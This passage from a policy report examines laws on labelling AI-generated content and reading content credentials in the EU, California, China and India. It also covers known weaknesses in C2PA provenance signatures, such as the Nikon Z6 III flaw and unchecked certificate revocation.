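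The advertiser's safest option is to put the label in the picture itself. The Commission also suggests that deployers use contracts to make sure their distributors show labels, but a small business can hardly negotiate with Meta. More than 8 million advertisers were using Meta's AI ad tools by early 2026, so their complaints might persuade Meta to move the label.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, LinkedIn, Pinterest and Snapchat. These platforms must assess the risks they create for society, such as harm to elections, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. One option the DSA lists is marking deepfakes prominently and giving users a way to flag them.

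The DSA doesn't directly require platforms to read or keep content credentials, because a platform can choose other measures if it can defend them. But it does make ignoring credentials harder to justify. Before August 2026, a platform could argue that too few files carried a mark. Now that generators have to mark their output, a platform that discards the marks gives up an easy way to find deepfakes, and the Commission could reasonably ask why.

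The possible fine is also twice as large, at 6% of turnover. In July 2026, the Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the DSA through addictive features such as infinite scroll. The case shows that the Commission will use the law against a large platform, but not that it considers missing AI labels a priority.

### The code of practice and its signatories

The AI Act doesn't name a technology for marking content, so the Commission had six independent experts write a voluntary code of practice, which it published on 10 June 2026. Section 1 is for generators and Section 2 is for deployers.

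For images, audio and video, Section 1 of the code requires both signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) concludes that no other technology fits the code's description of the metadata. A company could design its own signed format, as Apple did for Reference Image, but marks must also be interoperable, so C2PA is the obvious choice.

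This should fix one of the failures in Indicator's audits. In March, LinkedIn missed Meta AI's images because Meta had marked them only with unsigned IPTC metadata. Meta has now signed Section 1. If it keeps its commitment, its images should carry a signed record that LinkedIn can probably read. An auditor would have to post new images to check.

Section 1 also has a rule against removing marks, but it applies only when someone feeds a marked file into an AI system and the system transforms it. An AI photo editor must keep the existing mark where it can. The rule doesn't cover the software that shrinks pictures on upload, so it doesn't stop platforms from stripping credentials at that step. Signatories must also forbid their users to remove marks on purpose, but they will find this very hard to enforce.

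Generators have to offer a free way to check for their marks as well. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a journalist no longer has to try one company's checker after another. Freshfields lists four ways to do this:

- a standard software interface that sends each query to the right detector
- a public "signpost" in the file that identifies the detector to use
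- a shared detector run by a group of signatories
- another method that works about as well

A signpost would be the most useful to platforms, because their software could read it during upload and query one detector instead of several. According to PPC Land, companies must also delete a submitted file as soon as they have checked it. This partly addresses the concern that a social network would be giving its users' uploads to a competitor. But the code guarantees checks without volume limits only to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, so a platform with a billion uploads a day might still have to negotiate for that many checks.

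Section 2 offers deployers free icons in three versions. Two use words to show whether AI made the content or only modified it, and the third is a plain version that opens further information. In tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the versions with words such as "modified" better than those without. Deployers may use an equivalent label, but people must be able to see it without clicking. On a video, the label must appear at the start and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks.

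Separate icons for AI-generated and AI-modified content would have avoided much of the trouble with Meta's "Made with AI" label. An earlier draft of the code required deployers to distinguish the two, but the final version lets them choose whether to.

By 18 November, the European Commission had counted 103 signatories of Section 1 and 219 of Section 2. These were 266 different organisations, so 56 had signed both.

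| Section | Examples of signatories |
|---|---|
| Section 1 only | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Synthesia |
| Section 2 only | Bulgari, Iberdrola, Dentsu, the Lithuanian news site 15min |
| Both | Getty Images, Lenovo, Lufthansa, Black Forest Labs |

TikTok, X and Pinterest have not signed Section 1, and they don't appear to have signed Section 2 either. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, and Grok's developer, xAI, have not signed Section 1 either. TikTok's absence is the most surprising, since it had just joined C2PA's steering committee.

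Companies that haven't signed the code still have to obey Article 50. Signing mostly changes how a company shows that it complies. Regulators will check whether signatories have done what the code requires, while other companies have to show that their own methods are good enough. The Commission suggests that they compare those methods with the code measure by measure, and warns that they may get more requests for information. Following the code can also reduce a fine.

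Google and Meta complained about the rules while signing. Massin, writing for Google, said that more regulation while the technology was still changing could undermine the EU's aims of competitiveness and simplification. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warned of added complexity for providers and of a growing array of labels "overwhelming people".

The complaint about complexity is a weak objection to the code, because the code adds no duties to those in the Act. (Meta had refused to sign a different EU code, on general-purpose AI models, a year earlier.) The worry about too many labels is more reasonable, but platforms created much of the confusion by each using its own wording and placement. Common icons are one way to reduce that confusion.

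### California's duties for platforms

California's law began with SB 942, which the legislature passed in 2024 and which covered only generators. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. State senator Josh Becker, who co-authored the law, described the timing as unprecedented coordination with the EU, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

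The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended the law to platforms. It covers social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass-messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. A messaging service counts if people can send something to more than 100 users at once, so WhatsApp might be covered. News sites and stock-media libraries don't obviously fit any of the categories.

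California's legislature rewrote the platform duties before they took effect. AB 2713, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026, replaces the whole section from 1 January 2027. The enacted text is in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026).

| Duty | AB 853 as passed in 2025 | After AB 2713 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Data embedded in or attached to content | Also data "otherwise associated with" it |
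| Let users inspect the data | In the app, through a link, or by downloading the content with its data | In the app, through a link, or by downloading the data alone |
| Not knowingly strip | From content uploaded or distributed | Also from content that users download |
| Personal information | No specific exception | No duty to keep or show it |

Copyright owners had objected that the original download option would help people pirate films and music. The Motion Picture Association and the Recording Industry Association of America supported the rewrite, and both houses passed it with no votes against, according to the bill's history on CalMatters (2026).

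If a newspaper posts its signed photograph on a large social network in January, the law requires the platform to detect the manifest and show clearly that a camera took the picture, which camera it was, and whether the file has a digital signature. The platform also has to let viewers inspect the rest of the technical record. This is a much bigger change than another AI label, because most platforms currently show nothing on a genuine photograph.

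Viewers may still not learn who took a photo, because the inspection duty covers only "system provenance data", which excludes anything that could reasonably identify a particular user. The photographer's name is clearly excluded. The newspaper's name might be too if the newspaper has an account on the platform, although the platform is not allowed to knowingly remove the newspaper's signature.

The ban on stripping applies only to platforms that do it "knowingly". An engineer might not know that a platform's image software deletes manifests. That excuse should be much weaker from January, because the same law requires the platform to look for the manifest first. A platform that finds a manifest and then runs software known to delete it will have trouble claiming ignorance.

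The law also bans stripping provenance data only where keeping it is technically feasible. Cloudflare already preserves and re-signs credentials on resized images, so a large platform would struggle to argue that this is infeasible, though it might argue that re-signing billions of files is a different problem. But the law doesn't require re-signing. A platform that copied the old manifest into a smaller image might comply, even though this would make an authentic photograph fail its hash check.

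LinkedIn may also have to change its system. Its credential display may satisfy the duty to let users inspect provenance data, but the image files it shows lack a manifest, which could breach the ban on stripping that data.

In the earlier example, the share of posts whose origin viewers learned rose to 4% when a platform read and displayed every credential it received. If generators and cameras also signed 90% of files instead of half, that share would reach 7.2%. The California law promotes all of these steps, which no company can do by itself, but it can't make people look at the credentials.

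Under AB 853, cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from 2028 must record the manufacturer, the device and the time by default, as far as this is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications. They must also let users choose whether to include this information. The default matters most for companies such as Canon and Apple, whose customers currently have to find a setting and turn it on.

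A platform could limit the new displays to people in California, but it would be harder to preserve manifests only for them, because platforms usually serve the same stored copies to viewers everywhere. Viewers elsewhere may therefore benefit from the preservation requirement even if they have no similar law.

### The format gap that SB 1000 closes

As first written, California's rules allowed generators to use disclosure formats that platforms didn't have to read. SB 942 required generators to put a hidden disclosure in their output but allowed almost any format. AB 853 required platforms to read provenance data only if it followed a widely adopted specification from a standards body.

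A generator could therefore comply by putting all the required information in a private watermark, and a platform could comply while ignoring that watermark, so viewers would learn nothing. In *SB 1000* (2026), a June bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Becker warned that this gap could leave new kinds of disclosure unread.

SB 1000, also enacted on 30 September, took effect immediately. It requires a generator's hidden disclosure to be compatible with "widely recognized industry standards" (CalMatters, 2026). The disclosure must give the company's name, the system and version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether AI created or only altered the content. It must also be extraordinarily difficult to remove. A C2PA manifest alone doesn't meet that requirement, so most generators will probably need both a manifest and a watermark, as they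 will under the EU code.

Part of the gap may remain. Generators can use "industry standards", but platforms only have to act on specifications issued by "an established standards-setting body". Google's SynthID might count as an industry standard now that OpenAI, Apple and others use it, but Google is not a standards body. If a file reaches a platform with its SynthID mark but without its manifest, the platform may have no duty to read the mark.

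AB 2713's phrase "otherwise associated with" might cover a manifest that is stored online and linked to a file by a C2PA soft binding, such as a watermark. On that reading, a platform would have to look up the watermark and retrieve the manifest. The law doesn't define the phrase, and platforms will surely prefer a narrower meaning.

SB 1000 did not change the platform section, but it greatly increased the number of generators that must add disclosures. SB 942 applied only to generators with over a million monthly users. The law now covers any generator that the public can use in California, with a few exceptions, such as a temporary one for assistive technology. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that television, streaming and film services have also lost their exemption.

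From January, websites that offer models for download can't knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the required disclosure. This may reduce the supply of unmarked AI images a little, but someone who has downloaded a model can often switch its marking off.

SB 1000 also removed a duty to offer users a visible label. Becker's reason was that such labels imply unlabelled content is authentic. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in Germany. California now relies on platforms to make hidden data visible, while the EU requires deployers to label deepfakes themselves. California's approach is better suited to showing that a photograph is real, but it fails if platforms do this badly.

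### What breaking California's law could cost

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of violation counts separately. If a platform's failure to comply counted as one continuing violation, it would owe $1.825 million after a year (365 × $5,000). In early 2026, Meta took in that much revenue about every four minutes.

The amount changes enormously if each mishandled post is a violation:

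| What counts as a violation | Penalty per year |
|---|---|
| One continuing failure | $1.825 million |
| Four separate failures (detecting, showing, allowing inspection, not stripping) | $7.3 million |
| Each post, at 1,000 posts a day | $1.825 billion |
| Each post, at 1 million posts a day | $1.825 trillion |

If each post also counted again every day it stayed online, 1,000 new posts a day would produce $334 billion in penalties in the first year. No court would impose the larger sums, since the US and California constitutions forbid excessive fines. But a prosecutor who could plausibly threaten even 1% of them would have a strong position in settlement talks.

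It isn't settled whether each post counts as a separate violation, because the law has no rule on counting posts. A platform would argue that the legislature meant to count days, since one sentence of the law makes each day a discrete violation. A prosecutor could reply that this sentence adds to the count and doesn't limit it. Large counts have some precedent in California, where the state Supreme Court held in a 1973 false-advertising case that the number of violations depended on how many people had received the false statements.

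Counting violations by day seems more natural when a platform has failed to build an interface, since that is one failure however many posts it affects. Counting by file makes more sense when a platform strips provenance data, because the law forbids removing data "from content", and a platform does that one file at a time.

How violations are counted determines whether the law changes the payoff from labelling. If they are counted by day, the fine is well below the $10 million in expected avoided fines that the earlier payoff inequality assumed, and a cynical company might pay it rather than do the work of complying. If they are counted by post, even a modest number makes compliance clearly cheaper. Prosecutors could probably also ask a court to order compliance under California's general law against unfair business practices, so a company that paid the fine might still have to comply.

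Only the state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for the penalty, and a platform that loses must also pay their legal costs. An early draft of AB 2713 would have raised the penalty to $5,500. The legislature dropped the increase, which would have made much less difference than a provision on how to count violations.

### Possible challenges in US courts

No prosecutor can enforce the platform duties before 1 January. The law has applied to generators since August, but under SB 1000, a case brought against a generator before the amendments cannot continue if the conduct is legal under the new text. This would protect, for instance, a generator that had failed to offer visible labels.

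A platform could challenge the law under Section 230, the federal statute that stops courts from treating platforms as the publishers of their users' posts. In August 2025, after X and other companies sued, a federal judge relied on Section 230 to block another California law, AB 2655. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes AB 2655 as imposing removal and disclosure duties on large platforms before elections.

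AB 853 should be easier to defend than AB 2655, which made platforms judge whether political content was deceptive and then act against it. AB 853 requires platforms to pass on information that arrived with a file, but they don't have to decide whether a post is true or take it down.

Companies could also challenge the law under the First Amendment, because it compels them to publish information. US courts are more tolerant of such rules when the information is factual and uncontroversial, as the name of a camera usually is. The challenge would be stronger when a manifest is wrong. A platform could then object to displaying a false statement from a signer it has never dealt with, especially since the law requires an interface that "reliably indicates" where content came from.

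The federal government may also intervene. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides California's. Even so, the chance that California's law will be blocked gives platforms some reason to delay expensive engineering work.

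The technology industry has not fought the recent amendments hard. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, offered to support SB 1000 if the legislature amended it, and the June analysis recorded no opposition. Companies may have preferred the amended law to the original. AB 853's provisions are severable, so a court could strike down part of the law and leave the rest. If a court struck down only the platform duties, generators would still have to mark their files, but California's platforms could keep deleting the marks.

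## Compulsory checks at upload in China and India

China and India already require platforms to check files for signs of AI when users upload them. China's duty took effect on 1 September 2025, sixteen months before California's is due to start, and India's followed on 20 February 2026. Both systems concern labelling AI content, and neither requires a platform to tell viewers that a photograph came from a camera.

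### China's three notices

China's rules, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require AI generators to write a hidden label into each file's metadata. When someone posts the file, the platform must check for that label and put a notice around the post based on what it finds.

| What the platform finds | What the notice tells viewers | Value the platform records |
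|---|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

Suppose someone uses a Chinese AI generator to make a video of a flooded street. If they post the original file, the platform tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If an editing app has deleted the metadata but the person discloses that they used AI, the platform says only that the video may be AI-generated. If the person doesn't disclose it, the platform might still detect the generator's visible label in a corner and mark the video as suspected AI.

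In all three cases, the platform must also add its own name or code and a reference number to the file's metadata. The law therefore requires platforms to add provenance metadata at the stage when most Western platforms remove it.

Oddly, an honest declaration of AI use leads to a weaker notice than a metadata field that anyone can edit. The regulator was presumably allowing for people who declare AI use by mistake.

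The Measures require platforms to check metadata but don't specify how thoroughly they must look for traces of AI. A platform must add the third notice only if it detects such traces, and the Measures set no minimum accuracy for detection, so a company with a weak detector has fewer posts to label.

The notices apply to any AI-generated content, including text. An AI-generated cartoon dragon needs no visible label in the EU, but a Chinese platform adds one if the image's hidden label is intact.

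Generators must also add visible labels where their output could confuse the public. But a user can ask for a copy without a visible label by accepting responsibility for labelling it, and the generator must then keep logs for at least six months.

The Measures contain no fines of their own and leave penalties to existing laws, but a company that ignores the Measures may have trouble launching its product. App stores must check a generative AI service's labelling materials before listing it, and companies must submit such materials when they register algorithms or undergo safety assessments.

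### A label without a signature

A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence*, 2025). It puts a short text in a metadata field called "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. The text contains the value from the table, the names or codes of the generator and the platform, and the number each gives the file. Two reserved spaces can hold security information.

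Unlike a C2PA manifest, the AIGC field needs neither a signature nor a hash of the picture. A company may put a signature in a reserved space, but in the standard's example the signature covers the metadata, not the picture. Watermarks are optional. Without further protection, someone could delete the field or copy it from an AI image to a genuine photograph.

The field also holds much less history than C2PA credentials do. A file may keep only one such label, with room for one generator and one platform. If the flood video moves to a second platform, that platform's name presumably replaces the first. C2PA lists earlier files as ingredients and advises against replacing old manifests.

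This simplicity does help platforms. Shrinking a picture breaks C2PA's hard binding, but a platform can copy the AIGC text into the smaller file without a signing key. All platforms also look for the same field, which should prevent failures like Pinterest's with Google's manifests. The format does little to stop people who want to cheat, but it suits files from people who follow the rules.

The visible label is also easy to remove. On an image, the text height must be at least 5% of the shortest side, or 54 pixels if that side is 1,080 pixels. But the label must sit at an edge or corner, so cropping a thin strip can remove it. On video, it has to stay on screen for only two seconds. The Measures forbid malicious removal and tools that help with it, but a platform that receives a cropped file without metadata can rely only on the user's word and its own detector.

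### India's declaration, check and label

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* defines this as audio or visual material that software has made or altered so that it appears real and could pass for a real person or event. Material that doesn't meet this definition, such as a cartoon dragon, needs no label.

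Rule 4(1A) applies to "significant" social media companies, those with more than five million users in India, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). Before publishing a post, the platform must ask the user whether the content is synthetic, use reasonable technical measures to check the answer, and add a prominent label if the user or the check confirms that it is. The ministry's FAQ, reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, gives the example of asking "AI-generated: Yes/No" and then checking metadata and detection signals. Platforms could easily do part of that check by reading content credentials.

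Rule 3(3) covers a wider group of services that let people create or share synthetic media. They must ensure that lawful synthetic content has a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. They can't offer features such as "remove watermark" or "export without metadata". A platform whose own image software deletes the metadata would arguably break this rule too.

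If a large platform knowingly permits or promotes synthetic content that breaks the rules, or fails to act on it, Indian law treats the platform as having failed in its due diligence. The platform then risks losing "safe harbour", the protection from liability for users' posts in Section 79 of the IT Act. Losing it could cost far more than California's $5,000 per violation, because the platform could face claims over the posts themselves.

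The final rules differ considerably from the draft that the ministry published in October 2025:

| Subject | October 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the visible label | At least 10% of the image area, or the first 10% of the audio | Prominent, with no fixed size |
| Content covered | All AI output, including text | Audio and visual content only |
| Routine edits, such as colour correction | Not expressly excluded | Excluded |
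| Services covered by Rule 3(3) | Those that create or alter synthetic content | Also those that publish or share it |
| Automated blocking of unlawful synthetic content | Absent | Required |
| Revealing a user's identity to a complainant | Absent | Allowed in some cases |

Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) describes an abandoned rule that would have put a banner across 10% of every labelled picture. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI generated content and combating deepfakes* (2026) notes that the wider scope could cover messaging apps and cloud storage. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) welcomes the narrower definition but objects that the public had no chance to comment on the blocking and identity provisions.

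The rules on visible labels may become stricter again. In March 2026, the ministry proposed that visual labels stay on screen throughout a video, according to SFLC.in (2026), an Indian digital-rights group.

### How a mandate changes the incentives

A mandate can stop generators and platforms from waiting for each other to act. In the earlier invented example, suppose the law made generators mark 90% of files, and made platforms read 90% of the marks that reach them and display 90% of those they read. Viewers would then learn the origin of 5.8% of posts instead of 1.2% (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2), even if just as many marks were lost before upload and viewers were just as inattentive. China's rules promote marking, reading and display. India's rules do less to promote marking because, WITNESS argues, they apply in practice to platforms and not to the companies that build AI models.

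China gave companies nearly six months to prepare. India released a draft in October but gave companies ten days to prepare after it published the final text. Nishith Desai Associates thought ten days might be too short for companies to change their software, update their policies and train moderators.

Indian officials and platforms disagreed about what was technically feasible. LexisNexis quotes an Indian official as saying that large platforms could already detect AI content. But SFLC.in reports that Meta had told a committee on deepfakes that permanent labels weren't technically feasible. SFLC.in also points out that taking a screenshot removes the metadata.

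Meta's objection is valid for permanent metadata, but it doesn't excuse a platform that fails to read a mark still in the file. Indicator's March 2026 audit came weeks after India's rules took effect. It wasn't a test of compliance in India, but its low scores are a reason to doubt the official's confidence.

A platform that fears losing its legal protection may label too much. Suppose that a million daily uploads include 100,000 realistic AI posts and that users declare half of them. (All figures in this example are invented.) The platform can run its detector at one of two settings:

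| | Cautious setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared AI posts caught | 40,000 (80%) | 47,500 (95%) |
| Undeclared AI posts missed | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Genuine posts wrongly labelled | 18,000 (2%) | 90,000 (10%) |

The strict setting avoids 7,500 misses but adds 72,000 wrong labels, and about two-thirds of the detector's labels would be wrong. It makes sense for the platform if a miss harms the platform more than 9.6 times as much as a wrong label does. In India, a miss might contribute to the loss of safe harbour, while a wrong label mostly harms the person who posted a genuine picture. WITNESS finds no right of appeal in the rules.

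The strength of this incentive depends on the word "knowingly". Nishith Desai Associates say the rules don't make clear whether a platform could lose its protection over an accidental miss. If courts decide it can't, platforms will have less reason to choose the strict setting. Until then, the firm expects some to label too much, which would lead users to ignore the labels.

China's "suspected" notice makes over-labelling even easier, because the platform doesn't have to assert that the content is AI-generated. Some viewers will probably read the notice as "fake" anyway. The legal article *Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations* criticises the Measures for overlapping duties, uneven standards and a lack of remedies. Without remedies, someone whose real footage gets the notice may struggle to have the notice removed.

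### Results so far

Neither country has a well-established independent measure of how many AI posts get a label. The audits by Indicator, Science Feedback and others were not designed to test the Chinese or Indian rules. China's Measures don't require platforms to publish a labelling rate. In India, Nishith Desai Associates suggest that platforms describe their labelling work in their periodic compliance reports, but a platform's own account would be weaker evidence than an outside test.

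China's internet regulator reportedly took action against ByteDance services in April 2026. If confirmed, this would show that the regulator had found some failures and was willing to act against a large company, but not what share of AI posts ByteDance was missing.

An auditor could settle this by posting three sets of AI videos in each country, one with the metadata intact, one with it removed but with AI use declared, and one with it removed and nothing declared. The auditor would also have to post genuine videos to measure over-labelling. The results for the undeclared videos would matter most, since people who want to deceive others will post theirs that way.

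### Labels that don't cross borders

The Chinese format fits badly with C2PA. If someone posts an OpenAI image in China without declaring AI use, the image's signed manifest doesn't count as the AIGC field that the national standard requires. The platform could treat the manifest as a trace of AI, but it would then tell viewers only that the image was "suspected", even though a signed statement from the image's maker is better evidence than an unsigned field. Writing the AIGC field into the file could also break the manifest's hash, unless the platform re-signed it.

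In the other direction, LinkedIn would probably also miss a Chinese image that carries only an AIGC field, as it missed Meta's images.

India has no national metadata format. The Indian official told the newspaper that the government endorses no single standard such as C2PA, and WITNESS points out that each company can therefore invent its own metadata. One Indian platform might not be able to read another's. The rules also don't require a signature, so a platform can't tell whether someone has altered the data.

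It is reasonable for India not to name a technology, since a better one may come along. California doesn't name one either, but it does require an established specification. WITNESS recommends that India do the same, and SFLC.in wants India to specify standards in line with C2PA. Without a specified standard, a large company has to build a system for India that it can't use elsewhere, and it will probably spend as little on it as the law allows.

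### Tracing users and removing posts

According to zgm.cn (2025), China's internet regulator says the Measures should strengthen the role of labels in supervision and in tracing content to its source, so labels are meant to do more than inform viewers. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helped issue the Measures.

The AIGC field identifies the generator and gives the generator's own number for the file. It doesn't contain the user's name, but the police could ask the company which account made the file. This works even when the file has spread far from where its author first posted it, as long as the field survives. Someone who makes a satirical video about an official therefore has good reason to delete the field, but the Measures forbid malicious deletion.

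India's identifier shows which intermediary's system made or changed the content. WITNESS objects that it doesn't record what the AI did, so a journalist who uses AI to translate an interview is permanently linked to a platform while readers learn nothing useful. It also warns that the government could make companies match identifiers to accounts. Separately, a platform may reveal a user's identity to someone who claims to be a victim. The rules require such disclosures to follow applicable law, but SFLC.in complains in *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026) that they prescribe no procedure.

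Labelling and censorship can use the same software. To comply with India's rules, a platform has to hold a post, examine it, and decide what to do before anyone else sees it. The rules already require platforms to use automated tools to stop synthetic content that breaks any Indian law, including false depictions of events such as riots or election violence. If a detector wrongly flags real riot footage as AI-generated, the platform could block it, and WITNESS says the person who posted it has no right to be told.

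The February amendment also cut the deadline for obeying an official removal order from 36 hours to three. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) reports that many agencies can send such orders through a central portal, Sahyog, with little transparency. In August, a minister listed the portal alongside AI labels and state detection tools as part of the campaign against deepfakes, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026).

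India's AI labelling rules make it easier for a government to silence critics. They give officials another ground for removing a video, which is that it is synthetic, and platforms have almost no time to check whether that is true. A government could also silence critics without any metadata, because India's power to remove posts didn't come from the labelling rules and the three-hour limit covers other unlawful content too.

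The ministry may gain more direct control over how platforms label content. Its March proposal would require platforms to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk losing their legal protection. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reports that an official said in August that the ministry might introduce this requirement separately. The draft says that advisories must be consistent with existing law, but SFLC.in notes that it doesn't require the ministry to publish advisories or consult the public on them. Platforms could therefore receive new labelling instructions without their users knowing.

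## Forged, mistaken and revealing credentials

A platform that has to read and show credentials will sometimes show false ones. If it tells viewers that a camera took a picture and the picture turns out to be AI-generated, many will blame the platform, just as photographers blamed Meta when "Made with AI" appeared on retouched photographs. Suppose a large platform displays ten million camera credentials a day and one in a million is forged (both figures are invented). It would show ten forged credentials a day, presumably on pictures that matter, since forging them takes effort.

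C2PA's published list of threats includes stolen signing keys, certificates issued to the wrong party and misuse of signing software. It also mentions a photograph of a television screen, which a camera would sign correctly. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. This should stop the simplest form of this kind of deception, but the check covers only still images, and a staged scene would pass because it is also three-dimensional.

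### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon (2025) released an update on 27 August 2025 that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Eight days later it confirmed a flaw in the mode that combines several exposures into one picture. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had used the flaw to get a certified Z6 III to sign a picture taken by a camera that had no certificate. He later got it to sign an AI image of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

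The signature on the pug image was genuine, but the camera had signed something it didn't capture. Nobody had stolen a key or broken any cryptography.

When Nikon suspended the service, it only stopped issuing new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which then deleted the certificate. Later in September, Nikon told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Honest photographers lost out too, because Nikon warned them that their signed pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

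heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* expected that a full solution would need another firmware update, for which Nikon had given no date. Nikon promised to announce when the service resumed, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December 2026.

### Why a revoked certificate can still pass

C2PA's trust list consists of certificate authorities. C2PA runs its own list because the authorities that browsers trust were approved for a different purpose. Any authority that meets C2PA's certificate policy can be admitted. A second list covers the authorities that issue time-stamps. *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026*, an account by the certificate authority SSL.com, dates the live trust list to January 2026.

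Removing an authority from the list would affect all its customers, which is far too drastic a response to one faulty camera model. Instead, the authority usually revokes individual certificates, declaring them invalid. This works only if verification tools check for revocation, and PetaPixel reports that the available tools didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced them to check, the forged pictures failed verification.

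The problem lasted into 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues took an AI image that Horshack's camera had signed and ran it through two checkers that had passed C2PA's conformance programme. Adobe's Inspect showed the signature as valid, while Verifieddit showed it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

C2PA made the revocation check optional partly to protect privacy. It permits only a method called OCSP, in which the checker asks the certificate authority about a particular certificate. The authority can then learn that someone is looking at a file from that signer. C2PA forbids the alternative, which is to download a list of all revoked certificates and search it privately, although Golaszewski's team argues that such lists protect privacy much better.

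The privacy objection is weaker for a social network. If its servers run the check at upload, the authority receives a request from the network rather than from a viewer. A platform therefore has little excuse for skipping the check, even if the standard allows it.

A platform can't rely on a single check, because a certificate may be revoked later. A platform that examined a Z6 III picture on 1 September 2025 would have found a valid certificate, because Nikon hadn't yet revoked it. If the platform stored only "valid", it would keep vouching for the picture indefinitely. It also needs to store the certificate's serial number, so that it can find and correct every affected post after a revocation.

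Under C2PA, a signature can remain valid after its certificate stops being valid if a trusted time-stamp shows that the signature was made before then. This makes sense when a key is stolen, since pictures signed before the theft are still genuine, but it doesn't help when a camera was faulty from the day it could sign.

### The independent analysis

In April 2026, Golaszewski's team published what it describes as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the researchers are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works for the NSA. In January 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies presented credentials as a way to keep trust in media from eroding further.

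Golaszewski and colleagues studied version 2.2 of the specification, several checkers and an early version of the conformance programme. For the formal analysis, they used CPSA, a program that searches for all the essentially different ways a protocol can run, given what one participant has seen. It assumes that an attacker can intercept and replace messages but can't break the cryptography. If any of these runs leaves the signer and the checker with conflicting information, the protocol has a flaw, even if nobody has exploited it yet.

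The team tested C2PA against five goals. Only the first two are goals that C2PA itself claims to meet.

| Goal | Set by | Why C2PA falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers detect tampering with the signed record | C2PA | They may accept a key known to be compromised |
| Checkers detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA | Same |
| Signer and checker agree on the time-stamp | Researchers | Someone can replace the time-stamp |
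| Checkers using the same rules agree with one another | Researchers | Approved tools gave opposite results |
| Checkers detect changes to any part of the file | Researchers | Signers may leave parts unprotected |

The formal analysis revealed the time-stamp flaw. A time-stamp authority signs the credential's signature, but nothing in the signed record refers back to the time-stamp, so someone can replace the time-stamp with another without causing an error. An honest authority stamps the current time, so the forger can presumably make a picture look newer but not older. That could still do harm, for example if a photograph of shelling signed the day before a ceasefire appeared to show a breach of it.

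Details that the hash doesn't protect matter because checkers may display them. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS location outside the hash so that people can remove it later. The researchers changed the location in one picture, and an approved checker, Proofmode Verify, showed the false place without a warning. So a platform can't tell which details are safe to show even from C2PA's higher security level, which the Pixel 10 has reached. It has to work out which fields the hash covers and hide the rest.

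Credentials can also fail without an attacker. The credential on an image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential like this could fail before that period ends.

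The claim that C2PA misses all five goals makes its problems sound worse than they are. The first two goals fail when an attacker has a compromised key or a faulty camera, which isn't the normal case. The fifth criticism is of a choice C2PA made deliberately, for privacy. But approved checkers give conflicting results, which is a clear failure and the one a platform's users are most likely to notice.

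### What the researchers want, and what C2PA has answered

The researchers want C2PA to require revocation checks, tie time-stamps securely to the content and protect the whole file. To let people remove a location, they propose additional signatures instead of unprotected fields. They also call for consistent results across checkers, independent security audits of approved products, and clearer public statements about what credentials can do. Until then, they advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

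That advice is right for a platform tempted to label a post "real photo", but it seems too strict for a newsroom that signs its own pictures and can confirm them by other means.

C2PA adopted some of the suggestions in version 2.3, which came out before the analysis. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. C2PA doesn't seem to have published a direct reply.

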